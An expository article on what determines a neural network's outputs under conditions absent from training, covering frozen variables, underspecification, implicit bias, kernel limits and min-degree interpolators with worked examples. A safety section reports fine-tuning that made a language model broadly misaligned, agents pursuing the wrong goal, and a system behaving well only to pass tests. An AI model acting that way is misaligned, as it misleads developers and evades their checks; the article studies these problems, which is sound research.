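# What fixes a neural network's behavior under conditions never present in training

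## Why training data leave behavior in unseen conditions open

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behavior from examples. A programmer writes the general form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs match the examples. The examples never cover every input the program could receive, so every trained network also has behavior that no example checked. Research on what determines that behavior goes by several names, including out-of-distribution generalization (performance on inputs unlike the training data) and implicit bias (the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others).

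Suppose a network has ten inputs, each either +1 or −1. One input, c, is +1 in every training example; it might record the position of a switch that nobody touched while collecting the data. After training, the network gives the correct output on every example. If someone then sets c to −1, the network still computes an output, as it would for any other input, but the training examples alone don't determine what that output is.

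The training data did not. Write x for the ten inputs together and f(x) for the rule that the examples follow, and compare f with a second function:

g(x) = f(x) + (1 − c)·D(x)

Suppose an input c equals +1 in every training example, and f(x) fits the data exactly. Then g(x, c) = f(x) + (1 − c)D(x) also fits exactly for any function D, because 1 − c is zero when c = +1. When c = −1, g equals f(x) + 2D(x), which can take any value because D is free. For example, suppose the correct output is the first input, x₁, and f(x) = x₁. If D(x) = 0, the network ignores c. If D(x) = −x₁, it computes c·x₁, which is right on all the training data but has the wrong sign when c = −1. If D(x) = (5 − x₁)/2, it outputs 5 whenever c = −1. All three fit the data perfectly, so fit gives no reason to prefer one over another. A function that fits all the training data exactly is called an interpolator, and an input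 like c that keeps one value throughout training is called a frozen variable.

This construction comes from *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), where the frozen-bit case is called the "canonical holdout". The setup assumes that the network has seen every input with c = +1. With ten input bits, that means 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The data leave the outputs for the other 512 undecided, so if each output is +1 or −1, 2⁵¹² different functions fit the data, a number with 155 digits. More data from the same source cannot reduce that number. Since a shortage of examples is no longer an issue, the remaining question is which of these functions the training procedure reaches.

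The usual check, testing a network on examples kept out of training, doesn't help if those examples come from the same source, because c is +1 in all of them too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gave this problem its common name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The paper describes cases from medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and language processing in which such predictors behaved very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification as the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside it.

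### How training sets the weights

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In doing so, the network computes features, which are quantities that later layers can use. In an image network, early layers may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into detectors for faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). These features arise during training and are not written in by hand.

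Training begins with initialization, which gives the weights random starting values. A formula called the loss then measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, for example by averaging the squared differences over all training examples. The gradient of the loss states, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

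new weight = old weight − (step size) × (gradient for that weight)

and repeats this many times. Each step changes the network, which changes the gradient, which determines the next step, a feedback loop that *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) identifies as one reason why the course of training is hard to follow. The loss is an average over training examples and nothing else. If c is never −1, no term in it depends on whether the output at c = −1 is right.

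Weight decay modifies this procedure by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step, which favors networks with small weights. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on a narrower set of examples, such as X-ray images for a general model.

Since more than one function fits the training data perfectly, these ingredients have to determine which one training finds. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the simplest example. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the loss is the squared error, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. The finished model therefore depends on the random starting point, which the data do not affect. The next section works out what that means for c. Larger networks also have a bias toward simple functions, in several precise senses that later theorems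 spell out.

### Three kinds of unseen condition

An unseen condition is a property, or combination of properties, that no training input has. The frozen variable is the simplest kind, and it also occurs outside toy problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Reaching the coin and reaching that location had earned the same reward in every training level, just as x₁ and c·x₁ have the same loss.

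In other cases, every part of an input is familiar from training and only the combination is new. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a network that must learn the majority of three votes, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1. Voters 1 and 2 each vote −1 in some training examples but never both at once. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is therefore zero on all the training data, so adding any multiple of it to the learned function, even one that varies with the input, leaves the fit unchanged. The majority is −1 whenever voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, but a network can fit the training data and still give a different output in that case.

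Training data can also leave open how a network handles new combinations of familiar parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which a model must carry out "jump twice and turn left" after training on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left". *AnyGoal* (2026) deals with models that predict how a scene will change after an action. Such models may agree on the training data but disagree on new pairings of familiar objects and actions, even though the physics stays the same. A network is better placed to handle new combinations than a change in a frozen variable, because training encourages it to learn features for each part, and it may be able to reuse them together.

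An input can also lie far from all the training data. For example, a network trained on temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees may receive 400. The training temperatures varied only over a limited range, so the output depends on how the learned function continues beyond it. An input can lie outside the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages, without being far from the data in this sense. With many input variables, most test points lie outside the hull, as *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes, and networks handle many of these points well.

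These kinds overlap, and some cases fall between them. The point c = −1 also lies outside the convex hull of data in which c is always +1, and so does the double negative vote. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes an in-between case, in which a network trained to recognize forks from pictures of three-tined and five-tined ones is tested on a four-tined fork. The post compares this gap to a lake, with training data on nearly every side, and compares two-tined or six-tined forks, after training on three to five tines, to a bay. For any unseen condition, what training supplied about it determines what the network could have learned to reuse.

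### Conditions never trained and conditions no longer trained

Suppose now that c was −1 in a tenth of the examples during the first half of training, and +1 in every example after that. The network may have acquired a conditional branch, a part that affects the output only when a given condition holds. Whether the branch survives to the end of training depends on what weight decay and further training do to weights that no longer help with any example. A network that never saw c = −1 has the same recent history, but it had no examples from which to learn such a branch, so its output at c = −1 is whatever the rest of the network happens to produce. Evidence about whether a branch survives therefore does not settle what a network does under a condition it never saw, or vice versa.

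Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to move through small mazes to an object of one fixed color and shape, with a reward for reaching it and a small penalty for every other move. The agents met only one object at a time in training, so their behavior with two was "unconstrained by the training objective". Brown and Young then tested 108 of these agents with two objects in the maze, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would more often reach first, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agents mostly went for objects that shared features with their training goal, shape more than color. Their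 behavior was therefore systematic even where the training objective didn't constrain it, though not necessarily what a designer wanted.

Most of the agents had a second stage of training with a different goal. Preferences for features of the first goal persisted through this stage, even where the second goal lacked those features. Each stage lasted three million steps, so the result leaves open whether an unused preference would fade over a longer stage.

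### Effects without a direct signal

Because no training example contains the unseen condition, the gradient holds no information about the right output there. Training can still change that output, because seen and unseen inputs share weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its output is w·x. It starts at w = 0, and its only training example has x = 1 and the correct answer 3. Gradient descent raises w to 3, which also changes the output at x = 2 from 0 to 6, although no term of the loss refers to x = 2.

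The same thing happens with c. During training c enters the calculation with the value +1, so gradient descent can adjust the weights attached to it. When c becomes −1, the contribution of those adjusted weights changes sign. Larger networks share weights between inputs on a larger scale. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, centers on this sharing and measures how training a model on one example changes its confidence on another. Gradient descent therefore affects some of a network's behavior on unseen inputs. The only changes to the weights it never makes are those that would alter no training output.

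Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow topic can greatly change its answers to unrelated questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an openly available language model, on wrong advice in a single field (cars, careers or education). An automatic judge then scored the models' answers to unrelated questions from 0 (most misaligned, meaning most at odds with what the developers intend) to 9. Before this fine-tuning, more than 95% of answers counted as aligned. Afterwards, more than 40% scored below 3. Bad answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training material, but they also appeared on questions about everyday relationships and the model's worldview.

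Similarity of topic is a poor guide to where the effects of fine-tuning will appear. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, 2026) varied the topic of the fine-tuning examples separately from the task, the function the model performs in answering. Misaligned behavior carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. In all results of this type, however, the evaluation questions are new only relative to the fine-tuning data, because the model's original training covered an enormous range of text. The model already had many features for these questions, and fine-tuning may have changed how it used those features rather than taught it anything new.

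### Relevance to AI safety

Developers can train and test a model only in situations they can stage, but they need to know how it will act in others. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the writer Joe Carlsmith calls the hardest version of this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". If an advanced system could cause a catastrophe in some situation, nobody can safely put it there to see whether it would, so developers have to rely on training and testing elsewhere. Carlsmith grants that this alone need not make the task hopeless, since people trust friends they have never tested and engineers landed on the moon at the first attempt. He expects the difficulty to come from other problems that accompany it, such as evaluators who misjudge behavior even in safe tests, or a system that behaves well only to pass them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a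 formal counterpart of the coin experiment. If the training situations fit both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal once the situations change. The result shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often.

### Kinds of evidence

Exact theory can prove which interpolator training reaches and why, but only for models simple enough to analyze. Abbe and colleagues have theorems for three simplified model classes but only experiments for Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Controlled experiments cover more realistic networks. The researcher removes the condition from the data, so it is certain to be absent, and can repeat the run from other starting weights, but can only guess whether the result holds for much larger networks and messier data. Scale helps somewhat.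 *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) draws on more than 5,000 trained vision models, though it also notes that the field had no standard way to measure success on new combinations.

Experiments on pretrained language models test the kind of system people use, but researchers are uncertain what the original training contained. Audits examine released models directly. Auditors cannot rerun the training with the missing condition included, and they usually cannot inspect the data either, since disclosure about training data is limited and inconsistent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They therefore have to infer from a model's weights or behavior that the condition was absent from training.

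## Exactly solvable models: what gradient descent never changes

The simplest network has no hidden layers, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . When many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly, a short calculation shows which one gradient descent reaches. The training data determine one part of the weight vector, while the rest keeps its random initial value and can still affect the output under conditions absent from training.

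### Why some combinations of weights never move

When the loss is half the squared error, a training example with inputs x and error e (the output minus the correct answer) gives weight w₁ the gradient e·x₁, weight w₂ the gradient e·x₂, and so on. A gradient step on that example therefore adds a multiple of its inputs to the weights. With many examples, each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so does any number of steps together. Gradient descent can therefore change the weights only by a vector in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all such weighted sums.

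A list of numbers d is a frozen direction if it is at right angles to every training input x, meaning that d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … equals zero for each one. Then d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … never changes during training, because each step adds only multiples of training inputs to the weights w.

The simplest case is an input that equals 0 in every training example, such as an indicator for a word that never occurs. The gradient of its weight is e·0 = 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value. When the word does appear, the model adds that random value to its output.

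If a switch c equals +1 in every training example, its weight w does change, since e·1 is usually not zero. Most networks also have a bias, a constant b added to the sum, which works like a weight on an input that is always 1. Because c is also always 1 in training, b and w receive identical steps, and b − w never changes. The data therefore determine b + w but not b − w. Without a bias, the data can determine w itself. If the other nine inputs take every combination of values, the training inputs span all ten dimensions, and the only weighted sum that fits the correct output x₁ gives c a weight of zero.

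The final weights equal the starting weights' component along the frozen directions plus a part inside the span, which the data completely determine. If every weight starts at zero, only the part inside the span remains. It is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Every other perfect fit adds a component along the frozen directions, at right angles to this solution, so by Pythagoras' theorem its sum of squares is larger. The same reasoning explains the result in Vardi's survey that gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point.

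### Test error grows with the starting weights

In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) calculated how much error this causes on new inputs. In their model, a "teacher" with random weights produces the correct answers, sometimes with noise, and a "student" of the same form learns from P examples with N random inputs each. They split the student's weights into independent directions, each of which learns at a speed proportional to how much the training inputs vary along it. Where the inputs don't vary, the weights keep their starting values however long training lasts. Advani and Saxe call the set of these directions the frozen subspace.

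With fewer examples than inputs, a fraction 1 − P/N of the directions is frozen. For noise-free answers and very long training, their formula for the average test error reduces to

test error = (1 − P/N) × (variance of teacher weights + variance of starting weights)

Suppose there are half as many examples as inputs and the teacher's weights have variance 1. A student that starts at zero ends with an error of 0.5, all of it from directions it could not learn. A student that starts with random weights as large as the teacher's ends with an error of 1, because training does not change its weights in those directions, and random values there are on average farther from the teacher's weights than zero is.

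Once there are more examples than inputs, the starting weights stop mattering in the long run, because random inputs eventually cover every direction. When a variable is frozen, more examples don't remove the effect of the starting weights, because no example with c = +1 changes b − w.

Gradient descent learns rare conditions slowly. If c is −1 in one example per thousand, b − w moves about a thousand times more slowly than b + w, so much of the starting difference may remain after a run of ordinary length. When the answers are noisy, the student also overfits most in directions that the data barely cover, because it has to infer a weight from very little signal. Advani and Saxe found that overfitting was worst when the number of examples equaled the number of inputs, where the data barely cover many directions. A direction in which the weights never change adds a fixed error but no overfitting.

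Advani and Saxe found a frozen subspace in networks with several purely linear layers too. Chatterji and Long (2023), in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*, proved that the part inside the span still equals the minimum-norm solution in these networks. They then simulated networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In the linear networks, test error rose with the initial scale of either the first or the last layer. In the ReLU networks, it rose with the first layer's scale but not noticeably with the last layer's, a difference their theory doesn't explain.

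One response is to remove the frozen components. *Minnorm training* (Bansal, Advani and colleagues, 2018) does this by looking for the smallest weights that fit every training example exactly. The method keeps a running total of the error on each example and uses these totals to push the network toward a fit, while steadily shrinking every weight. The final weights are a combination of the training examples' gradients, with nothing left along the frozen directions. Bansal and colleagues tested this on three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units and 150 training examples. Under ordinary gradient descent, test error rose with the scale of the starting weights. With their method, it was the same at every starting scale and matched that of a network from which they had deleted the frozen components by hand.

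They also tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers. Test error was 1.82% with ordinary training, 1.74% with weight decay, and 1.46% with their method. The linear experiment is better evidence about unseen conditions, because they knew which directions were frozen there. Weight decay also shrinks frozen components, at a rate derived in a later section.

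### Feature strength: a worked example

Removing the starting weights makes the network's answer repeatable. Whether the answer is right is a separate matter, as a model with only two trainable weights shows. Let

f(c) = b + s·w·c

where b and w are the weights and s is a fixed positive number, the strength of the feature c. It sets how far the output moves when w changes by one unit. The correct output is 1, and c = +1 in every training example.

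The error is e = b + s·w − 1, so the gradient is e for b and s·e for w. Each step moves w exactly s times as far as b, and the combination s·b − w never changes. Call its starting value k. At the end of training two equations hold, b + s·w = 1 from the data and s·b − w = k from the start. Solving them gives

b = (1 + s·k)/(1 + s²)

w = (s − k)/(1 + s²)

output at c = −1: b − s·w = (1 − s² + 2·s·k)/(1 + s²)

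If both weights start at zero, then k = 0 and the output at c = −1 is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). This output is 0.98 for s = 0.1, 0 for s = 1, and −0.8 for s = 3. All three networks output exactly 1 on every training example.

With s = 3 and a step size of 0.05, every step that improves the fit at c = +1 pushes the output at c = −1 further in the wrong direction. The first error is −1, so b rises to 0.05 and w to 0.15. The output is then 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5 at c = +1 and 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.4 at c = −1. After the second step, b is 0.075 and w is 0.225, and the outputs are 0.75 and −0.6. Eventually b and w settle at 0.1 and 0.3, with outputs of 1 and −0.8.

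Training divides the required output between the constant and c in proportion to their squared strengths, 1 and s². The strengths are squared because a stronger feature gives its weight a larger gradient, and each unit of that weight then has a larger effect on the output. With s = 3, the constant supplies 0.1 of the output and c supplies 0.9. Flipping the sign of c changes the output from 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

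The same algebra covers the case from the previous section in which the correct output is x₁, and both x₁ and c·x₁ fit the data. If x₁ has strength 1 and c·x₁ has strength s, a network initialized at zero outputs x₁·(1 − s²)/(1 + s²) at c = −1. The network practically ignores c when s is small, and reverses its answer when c flips if s is large.

Strength can depend on the choice of units. Suppose one engineer records the switch as ±0.1 and another records it as ±3. Their networks agree on all the training data but give outputs of opposite sign when the switch moves. If the engineers instead record the usual position as s and the other as 0, only the constant remains when the switch moves. The output is then 1/(1 + s²), which shrinks as s grows but never changes sign. It is 0.99 for s = 0.1, 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.1 for s = 3.

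Random starting weights add the term 2·s·k/(1 + s²) to the output at c = −1. With s = 1, that output is k. For example, a network that starts with b = 0.5 and w = −0.3 ends with b = 0.9 and w = 0.1 and outputs 0.8 there. With the two starting values swapped, it ends with b = 0.1 and w = 0.9 and outputs −0.8. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ, the output at c = −1 varies between runs with standard deviation 0.2σ for s = 0.1, 1.4σ for s = 1 and 1.9σ for s = 3. A stronger feature therefore also makes the output depend more on the random start. Minimum-norm training would remove this variation, and at s = 3 every run would output −0.8.

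Classification networks usually train on a different kind of loss, such as the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the output for the correct class grows, so the weights grow without limit. In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) point out that gradient descent still leaves the frozen components unchanged, but the direction of the weights as a whole stops depending on where they started, because the growing part eventually dwarfs the frozen part. In the two-weight model, let F be the output at c = +1. The output at c = −1 is then ((1 − s²)·F + 2·s·k)/(1 + s²), and as F grows, its sign eventually depends only on whether s is below or above 1.

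This forgetting can take a very long time, because F grows only with the logarithm of training time, so each additional unit of F takes roughly 2.7 times as long as the one before. If s = 0.5, b starts at −1 and w starts at 1, then k is −1.5. The output at c = −1 stays negative until F passes 2, by which time the network already gives the correct class a probability of 88%. If training stops earlier, the starting weights determine the sign of that output. If s is exactly 1, the output at c = −1 stays at k throughout training.

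### Very wide networks and the kernel formula

In a network with hidden layers, the output is no longer a weighted sum with fixed inputs, because the later layers' inputs change as the earlier layers train. The simple theory nevertheless returns for very wide networks, those with very many units in each hidden layer. There, many weights share the work of fitting the data, and each needs to move only a tiny amount. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that as the width grows, the network stays ever closer to its straight-line approximation around the starting weights:

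f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (gradient of f₀(x) with respect to the weights) · (change in the weights)

Here f₀ is the untrained network. The approximation is a weighted sum in which the gradients play the part of the inputs. The argument about spans therefore carries over, with a frozen direction now being any change of weights that leaves every training output the same. For the squared-error loss, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived what a network of unlimited width computes after unlimited training:

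f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

X stands for all the training inputs and y for their correct outputs. The kernel K measures similarity between two inputs. It is the product of their gradients, summed over all the weights, and it states how much a training step on one input changes the output on the other. The terms work as follows:

- y − f₀(X) is the list of initial errors, which training has to correct.
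- K(X, X)⁻¹ is a matrix inverse that allows for overlap between training inputs. Suppose two training inputs have similarity 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and both have an initial error of 1. A correction of size 1 for each would overshoot, since each also receives half of the other's. The inverse scales both down to 2/3, and 2/3 + 1/3 is exactly 1.
- K(x, X) holds the similarities between the new input x and each training input. It carries the scaled corrections over to x.
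- f₀(x) is what the untrained network computed for x, and it stays in the sum.

If x has zero similarity to every training input, K(x, X) is a row of zeros and the formula gives f(x) = f₀(x). The trained network's output for x is then the same as it was before training.

The two-weight model is a small example. The similarity between the inputs c = −1 and c = +1 is 1 − s², and the similarity between c = +1 and itself is 1 + s². The formula gives (1 − s²)/(1 + s²) from a zero start, as before. At s = 1 the similarity between the two inputs is zero, so training at c = +1 leaves the initial output at c = −1 unchanged. Above s = 1 it is negative, so raising the output at c = +1 lowers it at c = −1.

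For a real architecture, the kernel determines how strong each feature is. Consider an extremely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases, and the ten ±1 inputs from the previous section. Let u be the fraction of inputs on which two examples agree minus the fraction on which they differ. The recursion that Jacot and colleagues give for the kernel then works out, up to a constant factor, to

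K = (√(1 − u²) + 2u(π − arccos u)) / 2π

An input has similarity 1 with itself. Flipping c alone gives u = 0.8 and lowers the similarity to 0.73. Flipping all ten bits lowers it to 0, because in a ReLU network without biases the units active on an input are those inactive on its opposite. With all 512 examples at c = +1 as training data and x₁ as the correct output, the kernel formula gives a prediction at c = −1 of about 0.81·x₁, averaged over random starts. This corresponds to s ≈ 0.33 in the two-weight model, so flipping one frozen bit in ten has little effect on the output of this kind of network.

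Each run also starts from its own f₀, and the kernel formula implies that runs with different f₀ agree on the training inputs and differ elsewhere. Jacot and colleagues checked this by training networks on four points of a circle, ten times at each of two widths. The average and spread of the outputs around the circle were close to the prediction, even with 50 units per layer. Lee and colleagues compared 100 trained networks of width 8,192 with their formulas and found that the average and spread of the outputs followed the predictions throughout training. They also found close agreement for an image network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, on 50,000 images from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

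These tests support the formula for wide networks and moderate amounts of data. The approximation error grows with the number of training examples, though a wider network can offset this, and the proof requires a small enough step size. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) treats the kernel version as a reasonable alternative to the network when the width is sufficient, but the paper belongs to a line of work that looks for theories beyond that version.

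### What these models leave out

The wide limit's main omission is feature learning, which, as Vardi notes, seems crucial to the success of deep learning. In this limit, each hidden unit's activity barely changes during training, so the network works with the features it had at the start.

A network with three weights is enough to show the difference. Let f = v·(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), start every weight at 0.1, and train on the single example x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with the correct output 4. The weight u₂ gets no gradient and stays at 0.1. The weights v and u₁ grow together until both reach 2, because gradient descent with very small steps conserves the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighboring layers, a result that Vardi's survey also covers. The output for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, which never appears in training, rises from 0.01 to 0.2 because both inputs share the weight v. The kernel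 formula, applied to the starting weights, predicts about 2.0 for this input, which is ten times too high. It fails because it is a linear approximation around the starting weights, and a network this small has to change its weights a lot to fit the example.

Feature learning can also turn a gradual preference into an all-or-nothing one. Vardi describes networks in which each effective weight is a difference of two squares, u² − v². If all the u and v start large and equal, training ends at the minimum-norm solution. If they start equal and tiny, it ends at the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The starting output is zero in both cases. If b and w from the worked example take this form, a tiny start puts all the weight on the stronger feature. Even at s = 0.9, the output at c = −1 is then 1, compared with 0.1 for the minimum-norm solution.

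The result also depends on the optimizer, and the derivations above assume plain gradient descent. Lee and colleagues also tested small random batches and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. But large networks are commonly trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the worked example, this division cancels the factor s, so b and w move equally far and the conserved quantity becomes b − w. If both start at zero, the output at c = −1 is (1 − s)/(1 + s).

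| Strength s | Plain gradient descent | Adam | Differences of squares, tiny start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.50 | −1 |

*Output at c = −1 after training to output 1 at c = +1.*

The sign changes at s = 1 in each column, but the sizes differ considerably. Adam's steps also generally leave the span of the training inputs, so the weights can change along directions that plain gradient descent would leave fixed. A weight whose gradient is always exactly zero still keeps its starting value if there is no weight decay.

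Normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network to a standard size, can make a frozen weight matter far more than these models suggest. Batch normalization subtracts from each value its average over a group of training examples and divides by the standard deviation. When applied directly to c, it turns the constant +1 into 0, so the weight that multiplies the result receives no gradient. After training, the layer uses its stored average of 1 and a stored variance close to 0. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, often 0.00001, to avoid division by zero. An input of c = −1 then becomes (−1 − 1)/√0.00001, or about −632. With a starting weight of 0.01, the output shifts by more than 6. Lee and colleagues expected their analysis to extend to batch normalization but left the theory for later work.

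## Theorems on which fitting function is chosen: frequency, degree and sensitivity

In the two-weight model, training divided the output between the constant and the frozen variable c in proportion to their squared strengths. The same happens in any network that behaves like a weighted sum of fixed features, so its output under an unseen condition depends on which features are strong before training starts. For several architectures, researchers have proved that the strong features tend to be simple ones. They measure simplicity in different ways, though, and these measures sometimes lead to different predictions for the same unseen condition.

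### Frequency and the gaps between data points

Suppose a network has one numerical input and its training examples lie at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The functions cos(0.2πx) and cos(2.2πx) agree at every whole number, because their arguments differ there by a multiple of 2π. If one fits the training data perfectly, the other does too. But at x = 0.5, between the first two examples, they equal about 0.95 and −0.95. The first function repeats every ten units, and the second repeats eleven times in that distance.

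Spectral bias is a neural network's tendency to learn the slowly varying components of a function first. Abbe and colleagues trace it to 2019 papers by Rahaman and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. On its own, the finding concerns only the order of learning. If the data contained a fast wave that no slow wave could match, the network would eventually learn it.

The order matters more when two waves match on every training example, because both then receive their gradients from the same errors. The slow wave removes most of the error first, and the fast wave stops changing once the error is zero. If the slow wave has strength 1 and the fast one has strength s, training from zero gives 0.95·(1 − s²)/(1 + s²) at x = 0.5, which is 0.93 for s = 0.1. The network fills the gap with a smooth curve, although the data would allow any value there.

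When each input is always +1 or −1, with no values in between, the degree of a product, meaning the number of inputs in it, takes the place of frequency. A product of higher degree changes sign in response to more inputs. For example, x₁x₂x₃ changes sign when any one of its three inputs flips, whereas x₁ changes sign only when x₁ flips.

### The min-degree interpolator

Any function of d inputs that are each +1 or −1 is a sum of such products, each with its own coefficient:

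f(x) = sum over all sets T of inputs of f̂(T) · (product of the inputs in T)

The coefficient f̂(T) is the average, over all 2ᵈ possible inputs, of f(x) times the product. For example, the majority of three votes is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

The degree of a function is the number of inputs in the largest product in its expansion, which is 3 for majority. The degree profile lists the sum of squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. Majority has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) because its one product of three inputs has the coefficient −1/2 and its three single inputs have the coefficient 1/2 each.

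For any set of unseen inputs, there are polynomials that are all zero on every seen input, with at least one nonzero on each unseen input. For the frozen variable and for the two voters who never both vote −1, these are the factors 1 − c and (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) from the first section. Two functions agree on all the seen inputs if and only if their difference is a sum of these polynomials, each multiplied by some function. Abbe and colleagues define the min-degree interpolator as the fit with the smallest degree profile, where profiles are compared at the highest degree first and at lower degrees only to break ties.

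Suppose x₁ is always +1 in training and the correct output is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄. Both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ fit and have degree 2, but the min-degree interpolator is x₂ + x₃x₄ because it has less weight at degree 2. The profile also decides between fits of equal degree that split the output differently among inputs that always match in training. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the correct output is x₁ + x₂, then 2x₁ also fits, but its squared coefficients add up to 4 instead of 2, so the min-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂.

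The min-degree interpolator is always unique. If two different fits shared the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and would have a lower profile, because averaging different coefficients lowers the sum of their squares.

Any fit has the form A + c·B, where c is the frozen variable and A and B do not involve c. Because c = +1 throughout training, the data determine only A + B, so replacing c·B with B keeps the fit and lowers the degree of every term that contained c. The min-degree interpolator therefore has no terms with c, and its output is the same at c = −1 as at c = +1.

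If x₁ and x₂ are never −1 together, the same argument removes every term that contains both. With the other inputs held fixed, this gives

f(−1, −1) = f(−1, +1) + f(+1, −1) − f(+1, +1)

The min-degree interpolator adds the effects of the two conditions, so it predicts a new combination correctly if the conditions act independently and incorrectly if they interact.

The majority vote is a case where they interact. When voter 1 votes −1 and voter 2 votes +1, the result is whatever voter 3 votes, and the same holds with voters 1 and 2 swapped. When both vote +1, the result is +1. The formula gives x₃ + x₃ − 1 = 2x₃ − 1 for the unseen case. To get the whole function, one adds (x₃/2)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) to the majority, which cancels the product of three and leaves

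(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

At (−1, −1, x₃) this function equals +1 if x₃ = +1 and −3 if x₃ = −1. The true majority is −1 in both cases, so the squared error is 4 either way. If only the sign of the output counts, the function is right when all three vote −1 and wrong when voter 3 disagrees with the other two.

### Three theorems

Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the min-degree interpolator in three kinds of network, each under its own assumptions.

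The first kind is the random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which the hidden units keep their random starting weights and only the output weights train. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The correct output depends on a fixed number P of the d inputs, and the unseen condition involves only those P inputs.
- The number of hidden units grows without limit, and then d grows as well.
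- The output weights start at zero, so gradient descent on the squared error ends at the minimum-norm solution.
- The activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, is "strongly expressive" up to degree P. Put simply, every product of up to P inputs has to appear in the hidden units at close to the greatest strength possible. The function (1 + z)ᵏ meets this condition up to degree k.

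The learned function is then the min-degree interpolator plus an error that vanishes as d grows, with high probability over the random weights.

The reason is how strongly a hidden unit expresses each product. The random weights are typically about 1/√d in size. The product x₁x₂x₃ enters a unit's output mainly through the product of the weights on those three inputs, which is about d^(−3/2), so its squared strength is about d⁻³. In general, a product of k inputs has a squared strength of about d⁻ᵏ. No activation function can make this much larger, because roughly dᵏ/k! products of k inputs share a bounded total equally.

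Weak features need large output weights. If mₖ stands for the sum of squared coefficients at degree k, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given function is, up to constant factors,

m₀ + d·m₁ + d²·m₂ + d³·m₃ + …

When d is large, the highest-degree terms dominate the norm, so the minimum-norm solution first makes those terms as small as the data allow, then does the same for the next-highest degree, and so on. The definition of the min-degree interpolator uses the same comparison.

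If the squared strengths were exactly d⁻ᵏ, minimizing this penalty would give an output of −r² + 2r·x₃ for the two unseen majority votes at any d, where r = (d − 1)/(d + 1). The outputs are 0.98 and −2.52 with 15 inputs, and 1.00 and −2.92 with 100 inputs. They approach +1 and −3 as d grows.

A simpler case is a variable c that is always 1 in training, so that x₁ and c·x₁ both fit. The squared strength of x₁ is d times that of c·x₁, where d is the number of inputs, so the two-weight model gives x₁·(1 − 1/d)/(1 + 1/d) at c = −1. For ten inputs, this is 0.82·x₁, and the kernel formula for a very wide ReLU network gave about 0.81·x₁. The simplified strengths are therefore close to those of a real architecture in this case.

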